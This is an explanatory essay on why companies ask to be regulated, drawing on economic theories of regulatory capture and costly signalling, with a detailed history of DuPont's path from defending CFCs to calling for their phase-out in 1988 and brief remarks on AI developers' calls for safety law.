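# Companies that asked to be regulated: DuPont, BP, Facebook and the AI developers

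## Why a company would ask to be regulated, and what authority it could gain

A call for regulation is a company's public request that government bind it, and usually its competitors, by law. Firms normally resist new rules because rules cost money and limit what managers can do, but some have asked for them. In 1988 the American chemical maker DuPont backed an end to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), long-lived chemicals that destroy stratospheric ozone and were used in refrigeration, foams and sprays. The oil company BP called for climate policy from 1997, and Facebook asked for internet rules in 2019. Developers of artificial intelligence have asked for binding safety law, most urgently in the autumn of 2026.

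People disagree about how unusual it is for companies to ask for regulation. Fred Krupp, president of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, said of companies lobbying for carbon limits that it is "very unusual for big corporations to raise their hands" and ask for regulation. An article from FEE, a free-market foundation, quoted Krupp and argued that, on the contrary, industry support for regulation is the norm. Its examples included Exelon, PG&E and PNM, three electric utilities that favored climate legislation and also produced a great deal of nuclear power. Nuclear plants emit almost no carbon, so a charge on emissions would fall mainly on the utilities' coal-burning competitors.

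The classic statement of that suspicious reading is Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler allowed that governments sometimes force regulation on an unwilling industry, but argued that as a rule the industry acquires it and benefits from it. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, curbs on substitute products, and help in fixing prices. He reasoned that control over entry is often worth more to an industry than cash, because any subsidy would attract new firms to share it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let any new trunk carrier start up since the board's creation in 1938.

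Economists and political scientists now use the term regulatory capture for regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Stigler's article is the usual reference, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there. Capture comes in degrees. An industry can shape a rule in its own favour and still leave the public better off than with no rule. An industry's satisfaction with a rule is weak evidence of capture, because almost any good law benefits some firm.

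A company that asks for a law also can't count on getting the one it wanted. Stigler himself noticed that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. When the American government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. The political process also lets outsiders press their own demands. These risks are one reason to look closely at what a company expects to gain when it calls for regulation.

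### The motives

Some companies want a rule because it will hurt their competitors more than it hurts them, a tactic economists call raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with predatory pricing. A firm that cuts prices to ruin a competitor loses money first and can only hope to recover it later, whereas a firm that raises its competitors' costs can profit at once, even if they all stay in business. A mandatory product standard may raise those costs at almost no expense to the firm that wanted it. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, gives the example of Arco, the largest refiner in a dispute over California's 1992 gasoline rules. Arco developed a cleaner gasoline that it wanted the state to use as the standard, then supported the rules against its own trade association. The industry became more concentrated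 afterwards.

Other companies would rather have one national rule than many local ones. A source told E&E News, in a story about climate regulation, that companies "hate a patchwork". AI developers in the United States face this problem now. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes states that have kept passing AI laws while the Trump administration has tried to remove regulation. A federal law with preemption, meaning that it overrides or blocks state laws on the same matter, could add a duty and still reduce a developer's total regulatory burden.

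A company may also ask for a mild law to avoid a stricter one. *Breaking ranks* (2025), a study of business positions on environmental policy, finds this among American oil and gas companies, some of which moved from opposing federal methane rules to supporting them for strategic reasons once reform looked inevitable. Such support is hard to distinguish from conviction until the pressure for reform lifts.

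Regulation can also let a company shift blame to the government. A social network that removes a post because a statute requires it can tell an angry user to complain to the legislature. If the political scientist Louis Pauly is right, governments similarly let markets take the blame for painful economic results.

Law can create customers too. A ban on an old product obliges buyers to find a replacement, and DuPont was developing replacements for CFCs.

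Finally, the people who run a company may believe that its industry is doing harm that no single firm can stop. An AI developer that delays a model for months of safety tests may lose its customers to one that skips the tests, and the danger remains. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, notes that competitors want to know that others are taking precautions, so that nobody has to skip them to keep up. A law that binds everyone can supply some of that assurance. Voluntary promises have supplied less of it. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. The retreat alone does not show whether restraint puts a company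 acting alone at too great a disadvantage or the companies never meant the promises very seriously.

These motives mix, often within the same company. In *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) observed that one rule can both make consumers better off and raise some producers' profits, so evidence for either explanation does not refute the other. They offered a test that can rule out the profit-seeking explanation but cannot confirm it. The explanation fails if the rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring in extra profit.

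### Why the same rule costs some firms more

Much of the suspicion about large companies that ask to be regulated arises because a fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden on smaller firms. Suppose a safety law requires every firm in an industry to spend $50 million a year on audits, record-keeping and lawyers. That is 0.5% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $10 billion, but 50% for a firm with revenue of $100 million, which would probably close or never open.

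Macedoni and Weinberger, two economists writing in *ProMarket*, argue that a fixed regulatory cost reduces every firm's profit but also drives out the least profitable firms, whose customers go to the survivors. For a large firm, the gain in customers can outweigh the cost. Their argument depends on the cost being fixed. A tax of 5% of sales would take the same share from large firms and new ones, and they expect firms of every size to resist costs that rise with output. Whether a large company benefits from a rule therefore depends on the rule's form as well as its strictness.

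The pattern appears in laws with respectable purposes. In the economist Sam Peltzman's view, as summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), established drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit the industry. R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent* applies the same reasoning to crypto exchanges that advocate licensing and technology companies that urge AI rules.

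Size is only one source of advantage. More generally, according to Salop and colleagues, a group of producers gains from a rule if it raises the market price by more than it raises the group's average cost. Suppose a rule adds $1 a unit to one producer's costs and $4 to those of the competitors whose costs set the market price, and the price rises by $3. The first producer then makes $2 more on each unit it still sells. If customers would stop buying at any higher price, the price cannot rise and the advantage disappears. Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* applies similar reasoning to climate policy, where limits on emissions shift market share towards firms that can adjust cheaply.

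A legislature can avoid unequal burdens by exempting small firms or scaling the duties to size, so that the $50 million falls only on companies that can pay it. A large company that asks for a law and also supports the exemption gives up the advantage its critics suspect it of wanting, which is better evidence about its motives than anything in its press release.

### When a call is worth believing

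Since anyone can say they want to be regulated, why should anyone believe it? The usual answer is that the statement has to cost something. A costly signal is an act that is believable because a company that did not mean it would find it too expensive. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that studies security and emerging technology, sorts such signals in AI policy by when and how the sender pays:

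- a public commitment ties the sender's hands, because backing down would be embarrassing;
- sunk costs, such as money spent on testing facilities, fall at the start;
- installment costs, such as continuing verification, fall later;
- reducible costs fall at the start, but the sender can earn them back over time.

Calling for regulation slightly limits what a company can do. The other drawbacks are unusual because they take effect only if the law passes.

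A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. Let R be what a company gains in goodwill, easier hiring and legislators' attention if others believe it cares about the harm. Let p be the chance that the law passes if the company calls for it, and c the law's cost to the company. For simplicity, assume the law cannot pass without the company's call. Calling for the law then has an expected cost of p times c, and the company gains overall whenever p times c is less than R.

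Now imagine two companies. The sincere one has already arranged its business so that it can live with the law. The bluffer has not, and hopes that the law will never come. The call tells them apart only if

p × c (sincere) < R < p × c (bluffer).

Set R at 10, the sincere company's cost at 4 and the bluffer's at 60.

| Chance that the law passes | Expected cost, sincere company | Expected cost, bluffer | Who gains by calling |
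|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | Only the sincere company |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 6 | Both |

At even odds, the bluffer would risk 30 to gain 10, so it keeps quiet, and anyone who hears a call for regulation can infer that it comes from the sincere company. At a chance of one in ten, the bluffer risks only 6, so it calls for regulation too, and listeners can no longer tell from the call which company is speaking. With these numbers, the bluffer joins in when the chance falls below one in six.

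In the model, a vague request for "sensible rules" doesn't impress anyone who follows politics closely, because there is no bill behind it and p is close to zero. Praise can also make the signal unreliable. If R rises from 10 to 40, the bluffer calls for regulation even at p = 0.5, because the praise is now worth the risk.

The simplifying assumption hides a further problem. If a law is likely anyway, the company will probably pay for it even if it stays silent, so the expected cost of calling for the law is only the increase in the law's chances multiplied by what the law would cost the company. Suppose the law has a 90% chance without the company's support and 95% with it. The bluffer's extra expected cost is 0.05 × 60, or 3, and it calls for the law. A call is therefore most informative when the outcome is in doubt and the company's support could change it, and rather uninformative when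 the law is hopeless or nearly certain. The oil companies that came round to methane rules once reform looked inevitable are close to the nearly certain case.

A bluffer can also call for a law in public while its lobbyists work to kill the bill, which lowers p, or to weaken it, which lowers c. Anyone judging the call therefore has to look at the company's lobbying too. E&E News reports that environmentalists question how much businesses lobby for climate rules and how much they lobby to make those rules as inexpensive as possible.

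A company that has a substitute ready to sell has a low, possibly negative, c because the law would bring it customers. It passes the model's test easily, so others can safely believe that it wants the law, even though it may be acting entirely for its own benefit. The test identifies companies that can afford the rule, whether through years of conscientious preparation or because they own the right patent.

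Denicolò models a case like this. A government wants to require a cleaner technology only if compliance is cheap. It does not know the true cost, but the two firms in the market do, and one of them can use the technology more cheaply than the other. The profit formulas in his numerical example imply that the rule raises the better-placed firm's profit by 56% if compliance is cheap and by 27% if it is expensive, while its rival loses at least three quarters of its profit. Because the better-placed firm would ask for the rule in either case, its assurance that compliance is cheap is not enough to persuade the government. Economists call such an assurance "cheap talk". To be persuasive, the firm has to act, for example by adopting the clean technology before any law requires it.

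Early adoption can still mislead the government. A firm that cares enough about later profits may adopt the technology early even when compliance is expensive, and the government may then impose a rule that does more harm than good. Denicolò thinks the conditions for this kind of signaling are restrictive and do not fit every firm that goes beyond the law. But his analysis does count against the common assumption that a company's early investment proves good faith.

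Whether a company is asking to be regulated also depends on whom the rules would bind. In December 2014, more than 200 firms, including Nike, Starbucks and Kellogg, publicly supported the carbon rules proposed by the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to LSE's blog. The rules were for power plants, so a coffee chain that supported them was mostly asking the government to regulate other companies, though it might have paid slightly more for electricity.

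### Authority, market power and influence

If people believe the company, it may gain only a week of favorable news coverage. A larger gain would be private authority, which is a non-state body's ability to get others to accept its rules or judgments as legitimate, without coercion.

Authority differs from market power, which is a firm's ability to raise prices or shut out competitors, and from lobbying influence, which is its ability to change what legislators do through money, access or information. A company can have plenty of both even if nobody thinks its opinion about the rules deserves respect. Hall and Biersteker, in *The emergence of private authority in the international system* (2002), distinguish authority from power by its legitimacy. Power becomes authority, in their account, when the people subject to it recognize a right to be followed, and consent out of persuasion, trust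 or even apathy. That recognition is public and covers a limited domain. Engineers, for example, may defer to an oil company on the design of wells and ignore it on taxation.

Hall and Biersteker divide private authority into market, moral and "illicit" kinds. They place companies in the first group, give non-governmental organizations and religious movements as examples of the second, and assign mafias and mercenaries to the third. A business that wants people to trust its moral judgment is therefore seeking a kind of authority that this scheme gives to others, and unlike a charity, it has to explain away a profit motive.

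In *Private Rules, Public Goods*, published in The Regulatory Review, the political scientist Jessica Green summarizes her 2014 book on how private bodies come to make rules. She calls their authority delegated when states hand over a task, as they did when the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, left private firms to check carbon-offset projects. She calls it entrepreneurial when private bodies write rules and persuade others to adopt them, as two non-governmental organizations did with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, now the standard way for companies to count their emissions. States tend to delegate when the powerful ones agree and an international body can supervise the work. Private bodies write rules on their own initiative when states are deadlocked.

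Green's definition is broader than Hall and Biersteker's. She includes Walmart, whose suppliers must meet its sustainability standards or lose it as a customer, and she accepts pressure and material benefits as ways of getting rules adopted. A supplier that obeys Walmart for fear of losing its business looks more like an example of market power. For companies that call for regulation, uncoerced consent is the more useful test, because it distinguishes those who respect a company's judgment from those who depend on its business.

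A company that calls for regulation does not fit neatly into either of Green's types, because it asks the state to write the rule and offers only a judgment about what the rule should be. Others might defer to that judgment for two reasons. One is expertise, which *A Theory of Private Authority*, a chapter of Green's book, treats as a main source of legitimacy and consent. A firm that makes a dangerous product usually knows more about it than its regulator does. The other is moral authority, which is private authority that rests on a reputation for acting on principle or for the public good. A company may keep its authority as an expert after losing its moral authority, as when a government still consults its chemists but no longer believes its chief executive.

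Lasting authority survives a change in the company's interests, leadership or reputation. The signaling model shows why this is hard to get. When a company calls for a law that would cost it little, the call can show outsiders that the cost is low, but it gives them no reason to trust the company's judgment on the next rule, which may be expensive. They learn more from whether the company keeps its position when costs rise.

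### Questions for every case

Companies' requests for regulation differ in how specific they are, whom they bind and when they are made. A company may endorse a named bill with penalties or only give a speech in favor of "rules of the road", and the rules it asks for may bind the company itself or mainly its competitors. A company that speaks before a law looks likely takes a bigger risk than one that joins at the end.

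Estimating what the law would have cost the company requires looking at its products, patents and size, and at whether the rule would have burdened others more. Outsiders can seldom put an exact figure on the cost, but they can usually tell whether it was large or small compared with the business.

Sometimes no law followed, and the company got credit for asking without being bound by new rules. Where a law did pass, its text may differ a good deal from what the company requested, and the company's lobbying between the request and the law is part of the record.

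After a company asks to be regulated, its interests may change. A new chief executive, a fall in profits or a friendlier government can each give it a reason to drop that position. If it keeps supporting regulation anyway, that is better evidence of its sincerity than its original call could be.

One test of the authority a company gained is whether people who didn't need its money or goodwill still accepted its judgment years later. These include legislators drafting the next law, regulators, scientists, campaigners who once opposed the company, and competitors who had to follow the rule. Praise in the week of the announcement is weak evidence of that authority.

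## DuPont and CFCs, 1974 to 1988

DuPont had sold CFCs under the name Freon for decades before anyone suspected they were harmful. Chemists at General Motors had found the compounds in the 1920s, when other refrigerants were poisonous or likely to catch fire. CFCs were neither, and they were also cheap and hardly reacted with anything. Manufacturers came to use them in refrigerators, foams, sprays and car air conditioners, and to clean circuit boards.

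That stability turned out to be the trouble. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured traces of CFCs in the air and worked out that nearly all the gas ever released was still there. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed what would become of it. Because CFCs survive in the lower atmosphere, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) pulls an oxygen atom away from a molecule of ozone (O₃) and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair off and the chlorine is free to start again:

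Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

One chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone screens out ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer leads to more skin cancer and cataracts.

### The promise and the aerosol ban

DuPont disputed the theory from the start. According to Multinational Monitor (1990), a magazine critical of large corporations, DuPont vice president Raymond McCarthy told Congress in 1974 that the theory was "purely speculative". In 1975 the company bought full-page newspaper advertisements defending CFCs.

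DuPont also pledged to stop producing CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment" (quoted in Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). Meanwhile, it asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for scientific results, and it joined other producers in spending $3 million to $5 million on academic research. The pledge did not specify how large a threat would count or who would decide whether the research was credible, and in practice DuPont decided.

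Consumers turned away from CFC aerosols before the federal government acted. In 1975 the household-products company Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFC propellants, and others followed. This put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and legislators in a dozen states introduced bills. A federal ban on nonessential aerosol uses took effect in 1978.

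Most European governments rejected the American approach, so Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and the other American producers lost about 20% of the global market. American factories could now make more CFCs than they could sell, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont had learned that a rule binding only one country's producers could hurt their business.

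DuPont supported some regulation in these years while still resisting rules aimed at its own products. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became chief executive in 1974, thought the chemical industry's habit of fighting every bill did it no good. DuPont helped draft the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, and in 1980 it broke with its trade association to support a version of the Superfund law on abandoned waste sites.

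### The quiet years

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend controls from aerosols to other uses of CFCs and eventually to ban them, after a National Academy of Sciences report predicted a 16% loss of ozone. DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and the companies that bought from them.

The Alliance hardly had to fight new rules, because the Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, had little sympathy for them, and in 1982 and 1983 the Academy cut the predicted ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. Measurements seemed to favor the industry too. In the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), an industry panel told a United Nations committee that total ozone had, if anything, risen slightly during the 1970s. But the panel also estimated that it could not detect a trend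 smaller than 1% to 2% a decade. In 1988 scientists reported a loss over the northern hemisphere that works out at roughly that rate, so the industry's method might well have missed it.

DuPont had been studying substitutes for CFCs since the mid-1970s and published its findings in 1979 or 1980 (accounts differ). In Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), Edward Parson, a historian of ozone policy, says DuPont's message was that several compounds were possible in principle, but all had serious problems, they would cost at least twice as much as CFCs, and developing any of them would take ten years. Most people took this to mean that replacing CFCs was nearly hopeless, which Parson thinks DuPont intended.

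Then the threat of regulation faded, and DuPont and the other producers stopped the research within about a year. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, said that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) gives the producers' estimate as two to five times the price of CFCs. Without a law, customers had no reason to pay that. Heckert's reasoning made commercial sense, but DuPont later told regulators that it had no proven substitute, and the lack of regulation was part of the reason it had none.

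### The shift of 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. Scientists argued about the cause, but the "ozone hole" alarmed the public as a slow downward trend never had. CFC use was also growing again, because sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joseph Steed and Mack McFarland, began to study how the growth would affect ozone. They concluded that it would cause significant depletion in almost every scenario they tested. The company's internal assessment recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior management agreed. Steed and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance, also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

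That September, DuPont announced its new position in a statement signed by Joseph Glas, the director of its Freon division. The company argued that current emissions posed no immediate danger, but that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth, so it "would be prudent to limit world-wide emissions" while research went on. It supported an international protocol to do so and asked the EPA to bring users, producers and environmental groups together to negotiate any American rules.

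This was DuPont's first call for regulation of CFCs. The company asked for something like a freeze, which was modest when EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that DuPont single-handedly broke the industry's united front. That is more accurate for the European companies than for the American ones. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont had lobbied its customers through the Alliance and waited to make its own announcement until the Alliance had made one.

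The statement also claimed that, with the right incentives, substitutes could reach the market in volume in "roughly five years". Parson maintains that DuPont, having done no research in between, only repeated in 1986 what it had said in 1979, and that environmentalists and EPA officials persuaded people to interpret it more hopefully. This may be true of the EPA workshop he describes, held in the middle of the year. But the September statement was more encouraging than the earlier report as he paraphrases it, because it estimated five years of testing, building factories and adapting equipment instead of ten years of research. In both periods, legislators and regulators relied on DuPont's judgment of what chemistry could do, which gave the company a form of expert authority whether its advice helped to delay regulation or advance it.

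### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. According to EJnet's summary, it froze consumption and production of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then required a 20% cut by 1994 and a further 30% by 1999. It also restricted trade with countries that did not join, so producers could not escape the cuts by shifting sales to those countries. At least 11 nations that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption had to ratify the treaty before it took effect.

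The cuts went well beyond DuPont's request. American negotiators had argued for eliminating CFCs altogether, and in Parson's account DuPont and the other American producers "screamed bloody murder" throughout the talks, protesting that they had accepted a freeze and were now being punished for it. DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont supported the treaty in the end because the alternative was a faster phase-out under American law alone.

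Officials were also considering that alternative. In *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (1987), written that March, the U.S. Department of Commerce asked how likely it was that a protocol would take effect within the time "we expect for EPA regulation". Only six to eight countries had by then ratified the Vienna Convention, the framework agreement for the protocol. The department also asked how the American delegation should set limits that allowed "an orderly and technologically feasible phase-in of substitutes", which was much the same thing DuPont had been asking for.

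On the day of the signing, a research aircraft flew from southern Chile into the ozone hole. The trade magazine C&EN (1988) reported that the aircraft's readings showed chlorine monoxide, the molecule that Molina and Rowland's theory required, rising to about 500 times its normal level as ozone fell sharply. DuPont did not change its position when the results came out that autumn.

### February and March 1988

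On February 22, 1988, Senators Robert Stafford and Dave Durenberger, both Republicans, and Max Baucus, a Democrat, wrote to DuPont and challenged it to keep its promise of the 1970s. Heckert replied on March 4, repeating the promise but declining to act on it, saying the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

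The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol on March 14 by 83 votes to 0, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467* (1988). The next day a report from the Ozone Trends Panel made the treaty look too weak. NASA and four other bodies had formed the panel in October 1986 to carefully re-evaluate the satellite and ground data and check whether apparent declines in ozone were real. More than 100 scientists took part, and McFarland was the only one from industry.

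The panel confirmed the declines, finding that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3% since 1969, and by up to about 6% in winter. Scientists had not expected such losses until much later, and the affected regions, unlike Antarctica, were heavily populated.

McFarland and Steed immediately recommended that DuPont curtail production. Senior management accepted within days, and on March 24, twenty days after his refusal, Heckert wrote to the senators again to say that the company now had "important new information" and would pursue "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the most damaging CFCs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, the company acted because its own analysis showed that ozone destruction would more than double over the next century under the treaty, even if governments brought in the full 50% cut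 in five years instead of ten.

DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs but had not said when. It was more specific in its call for stricter regulation, saying that the existing protocol was too weak and urging other producers and all nations to respond. Later in 1988, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas gave the turn of the century as the target and asked governments to ratify the protocol quickly and then use its review process to go further. Fifteen makers and users of foam food containers agreed in April 1988 to switch to replacements by the end of that year, which was easier for them because these were already on sale.

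Environmentalists were pleased. "A late conversion is better than no conversion at all," said David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council. Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, took the announcement as an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could soon be available, again treating DuPont as an authority on the chemistry. Mike Harris of ICI saw no great change because he thought it had been clear for some time that these CFCs would disappear. Companies with billions of dollars' worth of cooling equipment that ran on CFCs worried about where they would get supplies.

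DuPont denied that the senators' letter had affected the decision. But when its officials went around the Senate on March 24 to explain the new policy, they left out Stafford, who had initiated the letter.

### What the business was worth

DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer, with about half of American output and a quarter of global output. Its CFC sales were about $600 million a year, only about 2% of the company's revenue, so DuPont could lose the whole business without much harm to its shareholders.

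CFCs were not a very good business for DuPont either. The original patents had expired in the 1940s, CFCs had become a commodity, and DuPont had to give its large customers heavy discounts. In the early 1980s its after-tax operating profit on CFCs was about 3% of sales. If that margin still held in 1988, the company was giving up roughly $18 million a year.

The substitutes looked more profitable. Making them required difficult chemical engineering and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep small producers out. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the industry expected to sell them for five to ten times the price of the two most common CFCs. At five times the price, DuPont could sell 80% less by weight and earn the same revenue, though its costs would be higher too. Customers could afford the increase because the refrigerant was a small part of the price of a refrigerator,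 but they would pay it only once governments restricted CFCs.

DuPont's research spending rose and fell closely with the prospect of regulation. Falkner puts it at about $70 million for the second half of the 1970s. Another figure, $3 million to $4 million a year, is much lower and hard to reconcile with Falkner's. The spending fell to nothing in the early 1980s and resumed in 1986. After the treaty it rose to more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, probably more than the CFC business was earning.

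### Did DuPont already have the substitutes?

People often say that DuPont supported regulation once it had replacements for CFCs. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. makes a version of this argument, which *Lost in ozone again* (2011) reproduces. DuPont identified the compound 134a as a possible replacement in 1976, patented a process for making it in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time the Montreal Protocol was signed. In 1988 the head of its Freon division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market". Pielke accepts that science played some part, but he thinks economic opportunity mattered more, and that this opportunity existed only because there were substitutes.

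The dates are right, but a patent on a process does not mean that a company has a product. Chemists had known since the 1970s, and in many cases for decades, which compounds might work. The best candidates resembled CFCs but had less chlorine (HCFCs) or none (HFCs, such as 134a). They still had to find out whether the compounds were toxic, how to make them cheaply in bulk, and what changes the machines that used them would need.

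The press coverage of March 1988 shows how much of this remained undone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, company officials thought that alternatives for the key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away. Steed was optimistic about 134a but warned that "there aren't any guarantees". DuPont had recently tested a promising solvent for cleaning electronics and found it highly toxic to laboratory animals before the two-year trial was over. The position varied a good deal from one use to another:

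| Use of CFCs | Replacement | State in March 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Pump sprays and other propellants | In use in the United States since the 1970s |
| Foam food packaging | New blowing agents | On sale |
| Cleaning circuit boards | New solvents | On sale for some uses; another candidate had failed its safety test |
| Refrigerators and car air conditioners | 134a | Still to pass safety tests, which DuPont expected to take at least five years |

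DuPont had an interest in sounding cautious, because a long lead time was an argument for a slow phase-out. Six months later it announced plans to start commercial production of 134a in Texas in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone*. Either the March estimate had been conservative, or DuPont had decided to build a plant before the tests were finished. Parson's account is consistent with some of each, since he dates the many small breakthroughs that made the substitutes workable from early 1988 onward and says there had been none in any major use before the announcement.

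Dugoua's study tested this more broadly by counting American patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes, by year of application, and comparing them with patents on other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Patenting on the substitutes was low and flat until 1987 and then climbed. Her main estimate is that the Montreal Protocol increased patenting on the substitutes by 400%, while a second method gives 135%. She argues that if companies had been hiding finished inventions until a treaty made them valuable, applications should have jumped right after the signing. Instead, the rise was gradual and became statistically clear only in 1989.

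This is strong evidence against a secret breakthrough across the industry, but weaker evidence about DuPont alone, since one company's lead of a year or two might not show up in the total. Dugoua answers that several firms were working on the same compounds, so any firm that delayed a patent risked losing it to a rival.

Parson traces the story of the secret breakthrough to a 1993 article by researchers who had interviewed executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor, and believed them. He appears to mean an article by Maxwell and Sanford Weiner. Four years later, Maxwell and Briscoe claimed more carefully that DuPont had made "limited" progress on substitutes and trusted its laboratories to do the rest. That seems about right. The company had a head start, which is enough to make a rule attractive if competitors will have to develop substitutes too.

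### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont supported a worldwide limit on CFCs in September 1986 and called for a phase-out in March 1988. The existing explanations account for one of these decisions better than the other.

Fear of a law that would bind only American companies explains much of DuPont's position in 1986. The company had lost sales to European producers after the aerosol ban, its environmental manager expected strict domestic rules, and it said in its statement that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". Consistent with this explanation, DuPont did not support deep American cuts before a treaty existed. The threat of such a law persisted into 1988, when Congress was considering bills that went beyond the Montreal cuts. But it does not fully explain why DuPont called for the end of its own product, since a company worried only about unequal treatment could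 have defended the existing treaty.

Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to profit. In their view, DuPont saw in 1986 that a cap on CFCs would lead to a phase-out, because customers in growing markets would not stay with a product whose supply could not grow. DuPont also saw, they argue, that the phase-out would turn a poor business into a good one. On their account, the events of March 1988 only sped up a choice the company had already made. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont manager, testified to Congress that nobody discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. Even if that is true, it does little to weaken their argument, because managers who had settled the commercial question two years earlier had no need to reopen it.

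The best evidence for Maxwell and Briscoe's view would be a forecast of profits from substitutes written before September 1986. They had help from DuPont officials and describe what the company understood, but they do not produce such a forecast. Their account also does not easily explain why DuPont fought a 50% cut so hard in 1987 if it expected to gain from a phase-out. DuPont could plausibly have wanted the new market to arrive slowly, after the substitutes were ready and the old factories had paid for themselves, which would fit the 20 to 30 years it asked for. But that does not explain why it stopped asking for time in March 1988, since its commercial prospects had not changed between March 4 and March 24.

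The science had changed. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, draws on more than 35 interviews to argue that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials shaped the policies of both the American government and DuPont. McFarland, who worked for the company and sat on the panel, is a good example of how that could happen. Parson likewise describes the announcement as a reaction "in panic" to the panel's report, and *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (Parson 2003) links the new findings to calls for elimination that spread well beyond DuPont. The timing strongly supports both accounts for 1988.

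McFarland had presumably seen much of the panel's evidence before March 4, when Heckert wrote that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. The panel's rules may have kept McFarland from telling his employer, or management may have been unwilling to act on findings that were not yet public. If Heckert knew what the panel would report and still rejected dramatic cuts, then publication influenced DuPont more than the evidence did, which would strengthen the political explanation. Knowing what McFarland told his superiors that winter would largely settle the question.

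Publication had political effects, which DuPont's managers anticipated. They expected the report to bring the regulatory deadlines forward. The vice president for external affairs also warned that other producers might announce their withdrawal first, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the public credit. The science therefore probably determined when DuPont acted, but partly by changing what the company expected from governments and competitors. Profit and the fear of a law that applied only in the United States explain why management agreed so readily.

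The company may also have simply kept its word. It had promised to stop making CFCs if the evidence showed harm, and it agreed to stop nine days after that evidence arrived. Glas told The New York Times that his children had called the decision fantastic, and that "it felt good". *Making of the Ozone Hole* (Abbotts, 1990) repeats the remark, and there is no reason to doubt him. A harsher reading is that DuPont put its shareholders first throughout, and that it used the promise to hold off legislators and later honored it because each suited the business at the time.

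The harsher reading fits the years of resistance and the missing end date, but it is hard to disprove, because almost anything a company does can be described as serving shareholders in the long run. Because the CFC business was small, the promise was cheap to keep in 1988, but it would have been nearly as cheap to keep in 1986, when DuPont's own scientists told management that growing CFC production would deplete the ozone layer. DuPont instead asked for a freeze that year and went on selling Freon.

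## DuPont after the phase-out decision

DuPont's decision in March 1988 to phase out CFCs gave its engineers a say in how governments tightened the Montreal Protocol over the next seven years. Delegates had to know which uses of CFCs could end and how soon. Falkner points out that their governments never seriously considered setting up their own research programs to find substitutes. This respect for DuPont's judgment was limited. Environmental groups disputed its choice of replacements, and people living near its Teflon plant in West Virginia eventually learned that the company had kept quiet for years about a chemical in their drinking water.

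### Faster cuts for CFCs, more time for HCFCs

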